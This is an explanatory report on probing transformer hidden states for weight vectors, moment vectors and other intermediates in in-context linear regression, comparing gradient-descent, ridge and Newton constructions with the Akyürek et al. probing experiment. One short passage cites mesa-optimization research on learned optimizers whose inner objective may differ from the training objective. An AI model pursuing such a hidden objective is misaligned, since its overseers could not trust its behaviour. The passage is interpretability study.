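# Probing transformer hidden states for weight vectors in in-context linear regression

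## Linear regression in a prompt, and what a probe reads

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to carry out a new task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. For example, a large language model given a few French words with their English translations can translate the next French word. It is hard to study how this works in text, because nobody can write down the correct procedure for continuing a piece of text. Linear regression is much easier to study, because statisticians have good methods for it and every quantity those methods compute along the way has a formula.

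Researchers train transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on many small regression problems, and then search their internal activations for quantities such as the weight vector. The main tool is the probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the activations. Probes have found a good deal, but it is less clear what the findings establish about the network's own method, and most of the argument in this area is about that.

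### The task

Each prompt poses its own regression problem. The experimenter draws a random weight vector w of d numbers, draws inputs x_1, x_2 and so on, and computes each label as the dot product y_i = w · x_i, sometimes with added noise. The prompt alternates inputs and labels and ends with an input whose label the transformer has to predict. Because each prompt uses a new w, the transformer can't lower its training error by memorizing one. It has to learn a procedure for predicting labels from the examples in the prompt.

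Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set the pattern that most later work follows. They used d = 20 and drew both weights and inputs from a standard normal distribution. They trained the model on every prefix of the prompt at once, so it predicts y_1 from x_1 alone, y_2 from the first pair and x_2, and so on. With 40 examples in a new prompt, the trained model's squared error, divided by d, was below 0.001, close to that of the optimal method. The model can't have done this by memorizing weight vectors, because even the best match among the 32 million it saw in training would leave an error of about 0.2.

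Some recent papers change the task so that the model must output the weight vector w itself. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) calls this in-context weight prediction, and *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) uses the same task. A probe isn't needed to tell whether these models arrive at a weight vector, because it is their output. In ordinary in-context regression, the model outputs only labels, so a weight vector, if there is one, is somewhere in its hidden states.

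A transformer represents each item of the prompt as a vector and revises these vectors layer by layer. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) puts each label in the first slot of its vector and each input in the remaining slots. With d = 2, the input (1, 0) enters as (0, 1, 0) and the label 2 enters as (2, 0, 0). The positions that carry inputs are x-tokens, and those that carry labels are y-tokens. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. The paper's best model had 16 layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. A prompt of 40 examples fills 80 positions, so each such prompt produces 1,280 hidden states that a probe could read.

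In each layer, attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes scores over the positions, turns them into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of the transformed vectors to the position's own. A small feed-forward network then acts on each position separately. Causal masking restricts attention to the position itself and the ones before it, so the hidden state at the third x-token can depend on the first two examples and the third input, but not on the third label. The best estimate of the weight vector therefore changes after every example, and anyone training a probe has to decide which estimate to look for at each position.

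### The quantities a textbook method computes

A prompt with three examples is enough to show all of them. Let the weight vector be w = (2, −1) and the inputs be (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so the labels are 2, 1 and −2. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and let y be the column of labels.

The moment vector, X^T y, is the sum of each input times its label:

2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) − 2·(0, 2) = (3, −3).

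It takes one pass over the data and no division, but it is not w because it does not account for how the inputs overlap. That information is in the second-moment matrix X^T X, which here is [[2, 1], [1, 5]].

The least-squares weights minimize the squared error on the prompt's examples. When X^T X is invertible, they equal (X^T X)^-1 X^T y, which here gives (2, −1), the w that produced the noiseless labels. With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the convention is to take the one with the smallest norm. With only the first example, any vector of the form (2, b) fits, and the minimum-norm choice is (2, 0).

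Ridge regression solves the same problem with an added penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector, which gives (X^T X + λI)^-1 X^T y, where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 1 the weights are (21/17, −12/17), or about (1.24, −0.71), which are pulled towards zero. This pull makes the estimate worse when the labels are exact but can improve it when they are noisy. If the weights come from a zero-mean Gaussian with variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², then ridge with λ = σ²/τ² gives the posterior mean, the average of w given the data. (*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) has the penalty as dσ²/N, with N the number of examples, because the value depends on how the loss and the prior are scaled.) Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) explain in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* that this matters for a trained network because training minimizes squared error, and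 the posterior mean is the predictor with the smallest squared error. A perfectly trained model on this task would therefore make the same predictions as ridge, which approaches least squares as the noise goes to zero.

Gradient descent gradually approaches (2, −1). If the loss is half the summed squared error, its gradient at a weight vector v is X^T X v − X^T y. Starting from zero with step size 0.1, the first three estimates, or iterates, are (0.3, −0.3), (0.57, −0.48) and about (0.80, −0.60).

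On every dataset, the first iterate is the moment vector X^T y times the step size, here 0.1, because the gradient at zero is −X^T y. A linear probe can absorb a constant factor, so it cannot distinguish a network that has taken one gradient step from one that has only summed inputs times labels. Garg and colleagues used the same vector divided by the number of examples, here (1, −1), as one of their baselines. It is a reasonable crude estimate because the average of y times x tends to w for standard normal inputs, but it did far worse than their transformer.

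Causal masking means that each of these targets has a value after every example:

| Examples so far | Moment vector | Least-squares weights | Ridge weights (penalty 1) | First iterate | Second iterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (0.38, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.53, 0.16) |
| 3 | (3, −3) | (2, −1) | (1.24, −0.71) | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.57, −0.48) |

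After one example, the vectors in all the columns point in the same direction. After two, the moment vector has a positive second coordinate although the true weight there is negative, while least squares already recovers the true weights. With many random inputs, the vectors become nearly parallel again, because X^T X is close to a multiple of the identity and the moment vector is close to a multiple of w. These targets are therefore easiest to distinguish with an intermediate number of examples.

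A probe can also target the preconditioned input, which is the prompt's final input multiplied by (X^T X + I)^-1, rather than an estimate of w. If the final input is (1, −1), whose true label is 3, the preconditioned input is (7/17, −4/17). Its dot product with the moment vector is 33/17, about 1.94, which is the same prediction the ridge weights give. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) describes a stack of attention layers that approximates the preconditioned input, so a network could match ridge without ever representing w. Quantities like this, which an algorithm computes between input and output, are called its intermediates.

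### Weights read from the outputs

A weight vector can be estimated from the model's outputs alone by holding the examples in the prompt fixed, collecting the model's predicted labels at many new inputs, and fitting a linear function to them. Akyürek and colleagues call the result the implied parameters, and this report calls it the implied weights. If a model given the three examples above answered 1.24 at (1, 0) and −0.71 at (0, 1), its implied weights would be the ridge weights. Panwar and colleagues use this method with 2d test inputs and write the result as w with the superscript "probe", an unfortunate label because the method doesn't use hidden states. Garg and colleagues instead differentiate the model's output with respect to the last input, which gives the weights when the function is linear. They found that this gradient aligned almost perfectly with w once the prompt held at least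 d examples.

Implied weights are good evidence of what function the model computes but very little evidence of how it computes it, because any two methods that make the same predictions have the same implied weights. Finding implied weights also shows little, since the fit returns a vector for any model. Akyürek and colleagues checked how well a linear function described their transformer's answers when d = 8. With fewer than eight examples, the fit was imperfect and improved only gradually.

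### Why look inside

Researchers want to know whether a trained network runs a learning algorithm inside its forward pass, the single sweep of computation from input to output. Akyürek and colleagues hypothesize that the network encodes a smaller model in its activations and updates that model as new examples appear. The question has a longer history in AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined "mesa-optimization" for the case in which training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They worried that this inner objective might differ from the one the developers trained on. A transformer that ran gradient descent on the squared error of the examples in its prompt would be a small,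 harmless case that researchers could check in detail, unlike most candidates. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that ordinary next-token training produces such a process, with the inner model's parameters held in the activations. Their evidence comes mostly from sequences generated by simulated dynamical systems, a task closely related to in-context regression.

Hubinger and colleagues insist that being an optimizer is a matter of internal structure and that behaviour can't settle it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without optimizing anything. If they are right, no quantity of implied weights will answer the question, and somebody has to look at the hidden states. (A network that went straight to the closed-form solution would be learning from its prompt too. Whether it would count as a mesa-optimizer is doubtful, since it searches through nothing.)

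### Probes and interventions

To train a probe, researchers freeze the transformer, run it on many prompts, save the hidden states at a chosen layer and position, and fit a small model that predicts the target from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear classifier probe under that name and used it to measure how well each layer of a network separates classes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of language studies, the earliest from 2015, that asked similar questions, such as whether the length of a sentence can be predicted from a layer's activations. For regression targets, the probe predicts numbers instead of classes. A linear probe has the form W^T h + b, where h is the hidden state and researchers fit the matrix W and vector b. A nonlinear probe uses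 a small neural network instead. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) reported that they could recover moment vectors and least-squares weights with both kinds of probe.

There are two regressions here. The first is in the prompt, over a handful of examples, and its solution is w or close to it. The second fits the probe, using one row per prompt, and its solution is W. "Least-squares weights" and "ridge weights" always refer to the regression in the prompt.

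The usual score for a probe is R^2, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the target's total variance. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a bad probe can score below 0. Raw error would be misleading because the targets differ so much in size. With d = 4, standard normal draws and ten noiseless examples, each coordinate of the moment vector has variance 150, while each coordinate of the least-squares weights has variance 1. A mean squared error of 1 per coordinate is therefore excellent for the moment vector but no better than guessing the average for the weights. The score also has to come from prompts that were not used to fit the probe, since a linear probe on 512 numbers can fit 512 prompts perfectly even when the hidden states contain nothing relevant. A quantity is decodable if a probe can predict it on held-out prompts.

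A probe can decode information that the model does not use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) start from this point in *Pretty Linear Liars* and accept only an intervention as a test of use. An intervention edits a hidden state in the middle of a forward pass, then lets the rest of the network run as usual. A simple kind adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state, as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) does with a model that predicts moves in a board game. Emneby and colleagues call a probe intervention-faithful to the extent that the output shifts by the amount the correct answer would shift, so a change in the output alone is not enough.

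In-context regression suits this test because the expected change in the network's answer is easy to calculate. Suppose a probe reads (2, −1) from a hidden state after the three examples above, and the experimenter edits the state until the probe reads (2, 0). If the network uses that vector to predict, its answer at the input (1, −1) should fall from 3 to 2, and its answer at (1, 0) should stay at 2. If the first answer stays at 3, then either the network computes its prediction from something else, or the edit changed the probe's reading without changing what the later layers use.

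## Which internal quantities each candidate algorithm predicts

Two methods can give the same answer on every prompt while computing different intermediate quantities. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) gives the smallest case, a noiseless one-dimensional prompt with one example. Suppose x_1 = 0.5, y_1 = 0.2 and x_2 = 0.25. One method computes the weight w = y_1/x_1 = 0.4 and multiplies it by x_2 to get y_2 = 0.1. The other computes x_2/x_1 = 0.5 and multiplies it by y_1, which also gives 0.1. The two methods agree on every such prompt, but a network that uses the second never computes w, so a probe for w has no stored value to find.

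Failing to find the weight vector w in the hidden states is evidence only against algorithms that store w there. To determine what an algorithm stores, researchers build a construction, an explicit choice of transformer parameters that implements the algorithm. The construction shows which quantity is stored at each token after each layer. However, training may never produce those parameters, and the same algorithm may have several possible layouts. Akyürek et al. present their constructions only as upper bounds on the number of layers and hidden size required.

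### Gradient descent with the weights written out

Akyürek and colleagues build one step of gradient descent on one example from nine operations, each of which fits in a single transformer layer. Each operation copies numbers from one token to a later one, or adds or multiplies numbers within a hidden state. The feed-forward network multiplies using its GeLU activation function, because GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b) is about 0.8ab for small a and b.

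The first example of the three-example prompt from the previous section has input (1, 0) and label 2. Starting from zero weights with a step size of 0.1, the construction first copies the input to the y-token, so that input and label are in one hidden state. At that token it computes, in order, the current prediction, 0; the error, 0 − 2 = −2; the gradient, −2·(1, 0) = (−2, 0); and the new weights, (0.2, 0). It then copies the new weights to the next x-token and takes their dot product with the next input, (1, 1), to predict a label of 0.2.

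If a trained network worked this way, probes would find the error, the gradient and the updated weights in successive layers at the y-token, and then the weights and the predicted label at the next x-token. A linear probe would be enough, because the construction writes out each vector coordinate by coordinate. The construction also overwrites the old weights with the new ones to save space, so a deep layer holds only the latest iterate.

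For a longer prompt, the construction repeats the chain for each example. This is stochastic gradient descent, which updates on one example at a time, so its iterates differ from batch gradient descent's. Its successive weights on the three examples are (0.2, 0), (0.28, 0.08) and (0.28, −0.352), while one batch step on all three gives (0.3, −0.3). The chain never adds up the moment vector, but with a small step size the running weights stay close to the moment vector times the step size. A probe for the moment vector could therefore score well on a network that never computes it.

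Each update in the chain needs the weights from the previous example, so estimates for later examples appear in later layers. At one operation per layer, a 40-example prompt would take 360 layers, but Akyürek and colleagues' best trained model had 16. A network of that depth can't run the chain in this form and would have to use many examples in the same layer.

### Gradient descent without a weight vector

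Attention can use all the examples in one layer, and when it does, the hidden states do not contain the weight vector. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) uses linear attention, which omits the softmax that makes attention weights sum to one. Each example supplies a key and a value, and the token that receives the layer's output supplies a query. All three are linear functions of the hidden states. The layer multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query, then sums the products.

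Let the key be the example's input x_i, the value its label y_i times the step size η, and the query the input x whose label the network has to predict. The layer's output is then

Σ η y_i (x_i · x) = (η Σ y_i x_i) · x = (η X^T y) · x,

which is the prediction after one gradient step from zero. With the three examples, a step size of 0.1 and the final input (1, −1), the dot products x_i · x are 1, 0 and −2. Multiplying them by the labels 2, 1 and −2 gives 2, 0 and 4, which add up to 6, so the output is 0.6. The first iterate, (0.3, −0.3), also predicts 0.6 at that input. But the layer only ever added up single numbers, and at no point did a token hold (3, −3) or (0.3, −0.3).

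Each additional layer performs another step of gradient descent. In this construction, every token carries an input and its label, and the layer computes a prediction at every example's input as well as at the final input. It subtracts each example's prediction from its label, so after one layer the labels 2, 1 and −2 have become the errors 1.7, 1 and −1.4. The next layer computes the same sum with these errors in place of the labels: 1.7·1 + 1·0 + (−1.4)·(−2) = 4.5. This adds 0.45 to the prediction at the final input, raising it to 1.05, the same value that the second iterate, (0.57, −0.48), gives at (1, −1). The layers therefore carry out gradient descent by updating the labels instead of the weights.

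In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) prove that, for any number of layers, the label slot of the final token after each layer holds minus the dot product of the final input with the corresponding gradient descent iterate. The minus sign is a convention that the output step reverses. The proof allows each layer to multiply the gradient by its own fixed matrix. No hidden state contains the iterates themselves.

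Ahn and colleagues show that this layout is optimal for a single linear attention layer with standard normal inputs and weights. The training loss has a global minimum at one gradient step of size 1/(n + d + 1), where n is the number of examples and d is the input dimension. For 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the step size is 1/61. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on ten examples in ten dimensions and found that a simple rescaling turned its parameters into those of the construction.

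In a network of linear attention layers without added constants, a linear probe would have an R^2 of 0 at every layer for the moment vector, the least-squares weights and all the iterates. Reversing the sign of every input in a prompt also reverses the labels, because each is w · x, but leaves w and every estimate of it unchanged. Each layer multiplies a value, a key and a query, and since all three reverse, so does the output. Every hidden state therefore reverses. With standard normal inputs, a prompt and its reversed copy are equally likely, so each hidden state h occurs as often as −h with the same w and the same estimates. No linear function of h can then predict any of these vectors better than guessing the average.

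A nonlinear probe at the final token does slightly better because it can compute the component of the iterate along x from the input x and the predicted label. That component accounts for only 1/d of the iterate's variance, or 5% in 20 dimensions. A probe for the weights therefore fails even though this network runs gradient descent exactly.

An ordinary transformer has softmax attention, added constants and feed-forward networks, so the sign argument doesn't hold for it, and a linear probe might detect some information about the weight vector. But the transformer can still compute predictions without a weight vector. In that case, its hidden states should contain a predicted label that gets more accurate from layer to layer, and errors that shrink at the examples' tokens.

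An ordinary prompt also puts inputs and labels in separate tokens, but this construction requires each input and its label in the same token. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one attention layer can merge them. Under causal masking, that layer copies each input to the y-token after it. Akyürek and colleagues' chain starts with the same copy, so finding the previous input at a y-token in an early layer doesn't distinguish the two layouts.

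### Ridge weights, one example at a time

Ridge regression requires the inverse of X^T X + λI, and a transformer has no operation for inverting a matrix. Akyürek and colleagues get round this with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which corrects a known inverse each time an example arrives. If P is the inverse before a new input x, the inverse afterwards is

P − (P x)(P x)^T / (1 + x · P x).

Before any examples, P is I/λ. With λ = 1, the first example of the running prompt changes P from the identity to [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]], and the second changes it to [[0.4, −0.2], [−0.2, 0.6]]. Multiplying this matrix by the moment vector after two examples, (3, 1), gives the ridge weights (1, 0). The third example changes the weights to (1.24, −0.71).

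If a transformer used this method, the y-token would hold the input times the label, then the inverse matrix, then the ridge weights for the examples so far, and the next x-token would receive a copy of those weights. The weights would be exact after every example instead of converging gradually. The theorem covers a single update, and further examples need further layers, so a probe should again find the estimates for later examples in deeper layers.

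In 20 dimensions, the inverse matrix is symmetric and has 210 independent entries, more than a linear probe can recover from a 64-dimensional hidden state. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers with one attention head on 20-dimensional problems. The models matched least squares with a hidden size of 32 or 64 but failed with smaller ones. Even the successful models were therefore too small to write out the inverse matrix at one token. In 16 dimensions, Akyürek and colleagues found that a hidden size of about 32 was enough to come close to ridge regression, and they concluded that training finds more compact layouts than the one they constructed.

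Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) design a special attention layer that stores the matrix P in its own memory rather than in the tokens. The layer updates P by the same formula as it moves along the prompt, and passes only the resulting prediction to each token. Standard transformers don't have this layer, but it performs exact ridge regression without leaving P or the weights in the hidden states.

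### Preconditioning the inputs

The weight-free form of gradient descent requires every example's token to hold its error under the same iterate. A causal mask prevents this because the first example's token can see only itself, so its error comes from an iterate fitted to one example. In the running prompt, if each merged token sees only itself and the earlier ones, the prediction after two layers is 1.06 instead of 1.05. The 2023 paper by von Oswald and colleagues describes the stacked version as a biased algorithm that should be slower than true gradient descent. Its Proposition 2 gives an alternative that processes the inputs first and uses the labels only at the end.

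Write A for X^T X + λI. As in the previous section's example, the dot product of the preconditioned input A^-1 x with the moment vector is the ridge prediction, which holds in general because A is symmetric. To approximate A^-1 x, the network starts from z = 0 and corrects z at each layer:

z ← z + α(x − A z),

where α is a step size. Attention is well suited to this, because X^T X z is the sum of x_i (x_i · z), in which the raw inputs serve as both keys and values. The raw inputs don't change from layer to layer, so the causal mask causes no bias.

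With λ = 1, α = 0.2 and the final input (1, −1), z takes the values (0.2, −0.2), (0.32, −0.2), (0.368, −0.224) and (0.392, −0.229), converging towards (0.412, −0.235). A last attention layer uses z as the query, the raw inputs as keys and the labels as values. This is equivalent to taking one gradient step and evaluating the result at z. After four corrections, the layer outputs 1.86, compared with the exact ridge prediction of 1.94.

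Probes on this network would find an increasingly accurate preconditioned input at each x-token, but no weight vector or moment vector. The labels would not influence any x-token until the last layer. In one dimension with λ = 0, this is the (x_2/x_1)·y_1 route from the start of the section, since the preconditioned input is x_2/x_1² and the moment vector is x_1 y_1. Von Oswald and colleagues state the result for sequences in which each item is the label of the one before it, and the regression form here is a direct translation.

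After k corrections, this method makes the same prediction as k steps of gradient descent on the ridge loss with the same step size, so the two differ only in their hidden states. For k = 1, this method predicts (0.2, −0.2) · (3, −3) = 1.2 at (1, −1), and the gradient-descent iterate (0.6, −0.6) also predicts 1.2 there.

A network may also combine gradient descent with preconditioning. In the 2022 paper, trained stacks of linear attention layers beat plain gradient descent, but a variant called GD++ matched them. In GD++, every layer takes a gradient step and also multiplies each input by I − γX^T X, for some constant γ. This can lower the condition number of X^T X, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and gradient descent converges faster when that ratio is small. For example, if X^T X is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and γ is 0.05, the multiplication halves the first coordinate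 of every input and shrinks the second by 5%, so the condition number falls from 10 to about 2.8. Such a network should show both improving predictions and partly preconditioned inputs, and the 2023 paper reports both in its trained models.

### Newton's iteration for the inverse

Fu and colleagues propose Newton's iteration as a faster way to compute the inverse of S = X^T X. Each step replaces the current estimate M of the inverse with 2M − M S M, and the corresponding weight estimate is M X^T y.

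Take S = diag(10, 1) and w = (1, 1), so the moment vector is (10, 1). Run gradient descent from zero with step size 0.05, and start Newton's iteration from 0.05 times the identity. Newton's starting matrix gives (0.5, 0.05), which is also the first gradient-descent iterate. One Newton iteration gives M = diag(0.075, 0.0975) and the estimate (0.75, 0.0975), which is the second. The match continues, with gaps:

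| Gradient-descent steps | Estimate | Newton iterations with the same estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.05) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.0975) | 1 |
| 3 | (0.875, 0.143) | none |
| 4 | (0.9375, 0.185) | 2 |
| 8 | (0.996, 0.337) | 3 |

To see why, let M_k be the matrix after k iterations and let E_k = I − M_k S, which is zero when M_k is the exact inverse. Substituting the update gives

E_(k+1) = I − 2 M_k S + M_k S M_k S = (E_k)^2.

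Each Newton iteration squares the residual, so E_k = (I − 0.05 S)^(2^k). Since X^T y = S w, the error in Newton's estimate of w is E_k w = (I − 0.05 S)^(2^k) w. A gradient step changes an estimate v to v − 0.05(S v − S w), which multiplies the error w − v by I − 0.05 S. After t steps from zero, the error is (I − 0.05 S)^t w. The two errors are equal when t = 2^k, so k Newton iterations give the same estimate as 2^k gradient steps from zero. This holds for any S, and with noisy labels it holds with the least-squares weights in place of w.

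A probe that decodes (0.9375, 0.185) from some layer is equally consistent with four steps of gradient descent and two Newton iterations. Decoding the preconditioned input doesn't distinguish the two methods either because, if λ = 0 and the step sizes agree, M_k x is the same vector that the correction method of the last subsection produces after 2^k corrections.

Gradient descent and Newton's iteration differ in how fast they progress over several layers. Bringing the second coordinate within 1% of its true value takes 90 gradient steps but only seven Newton iterations. In general, the number of gradient steps grows in proportion to the condition number, while the number of Newton iterations grows with its logarithm. A fast rate would not identify Newton's iteration specifically, because other methods that use second-order information are also fast. Fu and colleagues claim only that trained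 transformers approximate some method of this kind.

Their own iteration starts from a multiple of S instead of the identity. It then skips through the steps of gradient descent with each gradient multiplied by S, rather than plain gradient descent. The same proof applies with S² in place of S.

Fu and colleagues also give a construction that runs k iterations in k + 8 layers with a hidden size proportional to d. Three layers set up the starting matrix, each of the next k layers performs one iteration, and five layers read out the answer. Each x-token holds x_t and M x_t, and no token holds the full matrix M. Attention can compute M S M x_t, which is the sum of (M x_j)(M x_j · x_t) over the examples, by using M x_j as both key and value. The proof uses full attention, so every token attends to all the examples and works with the same M.

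The labels stay in their own tokens until the readout, when the network multiplies each M x_j by its label, sums the results to get the weight estimate, copies the estimate to the final x-token and takes the dot product. A probe for any weight vector would therefore fail in the middle layers and succeed near the end, even though the network had been solving for the weights throughout.

The table sets out what each construction would leave in the hidden states.

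| Candidate | What the hidden states hold | Where | Order of layers | Is a weight vector there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, weights written out (Akyürek and colleagues) | Error, gradient, latest weights | y-token, then next x-token | Later examples in deeper layers | Yes, latest iterate only |
| Gradient descent in linear attention (von Oswald and colleagues, 2022; Ahn and colleagues) | Remaining errors at the examples, prediction at the final input | Tokens that merge input and label | One step per layer, all examples at once | No |
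| Ridge by Sherman–Morrison updates (Akyürek and colleagues) | Input times label, inverse matrix, exact ridge weights | y-token, then next x-token | Later examples in deeper layers | Yes, exact for the examples so far |
| Preconditioned inputs, then one gradient step (von Oswald and colleagues, 2023) | Preconditioned input, more accurate with depth | x-tokens | Labels enter in the last layer | No |
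| Newton's iteration (Fu and colleagues) | Approximate inverse applied to each input, then a weight estimate | x-tokens | Labels enter in the last five layers | Only near the end |

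## The 2022 experiment that decoded moments and least-squares weights

The constructions above leave different quantities in a transformer's hidden states, and Akyürek and colleagues probed a trained model for two of them, the moment vector and the least-squares weights. They posted the paper in November 2022 and presented it in 2023 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, which listed it among its top 5% of papers. Later work followed its approach of training a transformer on regression prompts, matching its predictions to those of a textbook method, and then probing for the intermediate quantities that method would compute.

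### The trained models and their predictions

Akyürek and colleagues took their training recipe from Garg and colleagues and searched over the number of layers, the hidden size and the number of attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel within a layer). Their best model had 16 layers, hidden states of 512 numbers and four heads. Each prompt contained 40 examples, and training ran for 500,000 iterations.

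The researchers first compared the model's predictions with those of textbook methods: nearest neighbours (which averages the labels of the most similar inputs in the prompt), one pass of stochastic gradient descent, one step of batch gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares. Their main measure was the average squared difference between two methods' predictions on the same prompts. On noiseless problems in eight dimensions, this difference was below 0.01 between the transformer and least squares for almost any number of examples, and the other methods matched the transformer much less closely. With fewer than eight examples, the model's predictions stayed close to those of the minimum-norm weights.

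When the researchers added noise to the labels, the best match became ridge regression with the Bayes penalty, which is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the weights. The table gives the average squared difference from the transformer, in units of 10^-5, on prompts with fewer than eight examples.

| Noise variance / prior variance | Least squares | Ridge with the Bayes penalty |
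|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 (same method) |
| 1/16 | 13.4 | 3.29 |
| 1/9 | 39.6 | 3.86 |
| 1/4 | 151 | 3.30 |
| 4/9 | 413 | 6.10 |

At the highest noise level, the transformer was almost 70 times closer to the Bayes estimate than to least squares. At each noise level, the researchers also tried the penalties suited to the other levels, and the Bayes penalty always fit best.

The algorithm that the models matched most closely also depended on their depth. For noiseless problems, Akyürek and colleagues trained models of each depth, choosing the best hidden size and number of heads each time. Models with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, although the match was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. The researchers call these regimes algorithmic phases. Ridge regression is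 not the Bayes estimate when there is no noise, so the models with two to four layers were not making the best possible predictions, which the researchers attribute to limited capacity.

The phases need not be three different algorithms. A single iterative method that takes more steps as the network gets deeper would produce a similar progression, because gradient descent stopped early shrinks its estimate much as ridge does. In the earlier example with X^T X = diag(10, 1) and true weights (1, 1), eight gradient steps gave (0.996, 0.337), and ridge with a penalty of 2 gives (0.83, 0.33). Both methods shrink the second coordinate to about a third of its true value and the first much less.

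### How they built the probe

Akyürek and colleagues probed the model's hidden states to find out how it arrives at its predictions. They chose the moment vector and the minimum-norm least-squares weights as targets because they expected variants of gradient descent and ridge regression to compute them. The experiment used a 16-layer model on four-dimensional problems, so it does not show whether the shallower models in the ridge-like and gradient-descent-like phases encode different intermediate quantities.

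The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of target, layer and number of examples. In the running three-example prompt, one probe would have to output (3, 1), the moment vector after two examples, and another would have to output (3, −3), the moment vector after three.

A probe has to find the right token as well as the right direction within it. The design handles this with a learned score s_t for every position t in the prompt. A softmax turns the scores into position weights α_t that sum to one. The probe then computes

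prediction = F(Σ α_t W h_t),

where h_t is the hidden state at position t, W is a learned matrix and F is the readout. For F, the researchers used either a linear map or an MLP, a small feed-forward network, with two layers. They fitted everything together by minimizing the squared error between prediction and target, then measured the error on held-out hidden states.

For example, y_3 is the sixth of the 80 positions in a 40-example prompt. If its score is 8 and the other 79 scores are 0, its weight is 0.974, so the readout's input is almost entirely the hidden state at y_3.

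Unlike the attention weights inside a transformer, these position weights do not depend on the prompt, because their scores are parameters of the probe. The probe therefore can't search a prompt for useful tokens, but its learned weights show where in the sequence a quantity is usually available.

### What the probes recovered

Both targets could be decoded from the middle or later layers, but neither could be decoded accurately from the input layer. The moment vector became predictable at around layer 7 and was best decoded at layer 8. The least-squares weights became predictable at around layer 12, which was also their best layer. For both targets, the two-layer MLP had a lower error than the linear probe, from which Akyürek and colleagues concluded that the model encodes them nonlinearly, although a linear probe would have been enough for their own constructions. An MLP can also do some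 of the computation itself, which makes its success harder to interpret.

To decode a target after n examples, the probes put most of their position weight on the hidden state at y_n, the earliest position where the target could be complete under causal masking. Once the prompt held four examples, the position weights spread evenly over the y-tokens from the fourth onwards. This is expected for the least-squares weights, because four noiseless examples in four dimensions determine w exactly and later examples don't change the estimate, so any of these y-tokens should serve equally well.

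For the same reason, 37 of the 40 values of the least-squares target equal the w that generated the labels. The minimum-norm estimate differs from w only after one, two or three examples. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the model holds a good estimate of w than that it holds the least-squares estimate in particular.

The moment vector is also closely related to w, which affects how to interpret the five-layer gap. With standard normal inputs and weights, a suitably scaled moment vector explains a fraction n/(n + d + 1) of the variance of w, where n is the number of examples and d the dimension. In four dimensions, that is two-thirds after ten examples and 89% after 40. A probe can therefore roughly recover w from a model that represents only the moment vector. The improvement by layer 12 is more interesting because the moment vector alone can't explain it.

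Akyürek and colleagues point out that the moments appear before the weights, which agrees with their constructions. This order is natural for ridge regression, which multiplies the moment vector by an inverse matrix. It fits less well with the networks in the previous section that precondition the inputs first and use the labels only at the end. But the order does not distinguish ridge regression from gradient descent, which also starts with a multiple of the moment vector and moves towards the least-squares weights. Probing for the inverse matrix and the iterates of gradient descent would show what happens between layers 7 and 12, but the researchers' two targets included neither.

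The paper plots mean squared error instead of R^2, on axes marked up to 0.06 for the moment vector and 0.04 for the weights. These limits are far below the targets' variances on unscaled data, so the plotted values are presumably on a smaller scale, and a low error does not by itself mean a good fit.

The input layer provides a better reference. Each hidden state there is a linear function of its token plus a constant that is the same in every prompt, so the sign-reversal argument from the previous section applies, and a linear probe can do no better than predicting the target's average. The probe's error is then the variance of the target. Dividing a deeper layer's probe error by this variance gives the share of the variance that the probe leaves unexplained.

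### The control model

A probe might succeed because hidden states carry a lot of information about the prompt, whatever the model was trained to do. To test for this, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on prompts in which w is always the vector of ones. Each label is then the sum of the input's coordinates, a rule the model can learn during training and apply without using the examples.

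The moment vector still varies from prompt to prompt in this task. With the three inputs used earlier, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), the labels would be 1, 2 and 2, and the moment vector would be

1·(1, 0) + 2·(1, 1) + 2·(0, 2) = (3, 6).

A control model does not need to compute this vector, because it already has the answer. If probes could recover the vector from the control just as well, their success on the original model would be weak evidence about in-context learning.

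The probes recovered the moment vector significantly less accurately on the control task. This is evidence that training on varied regression problems makes the moment vector more accessible, and that the probe isn't simply reconstructing it from the input information any transformer retains. The control is less informative about the least-squares weights, because those are all ones in every control prompt with at least four examples.

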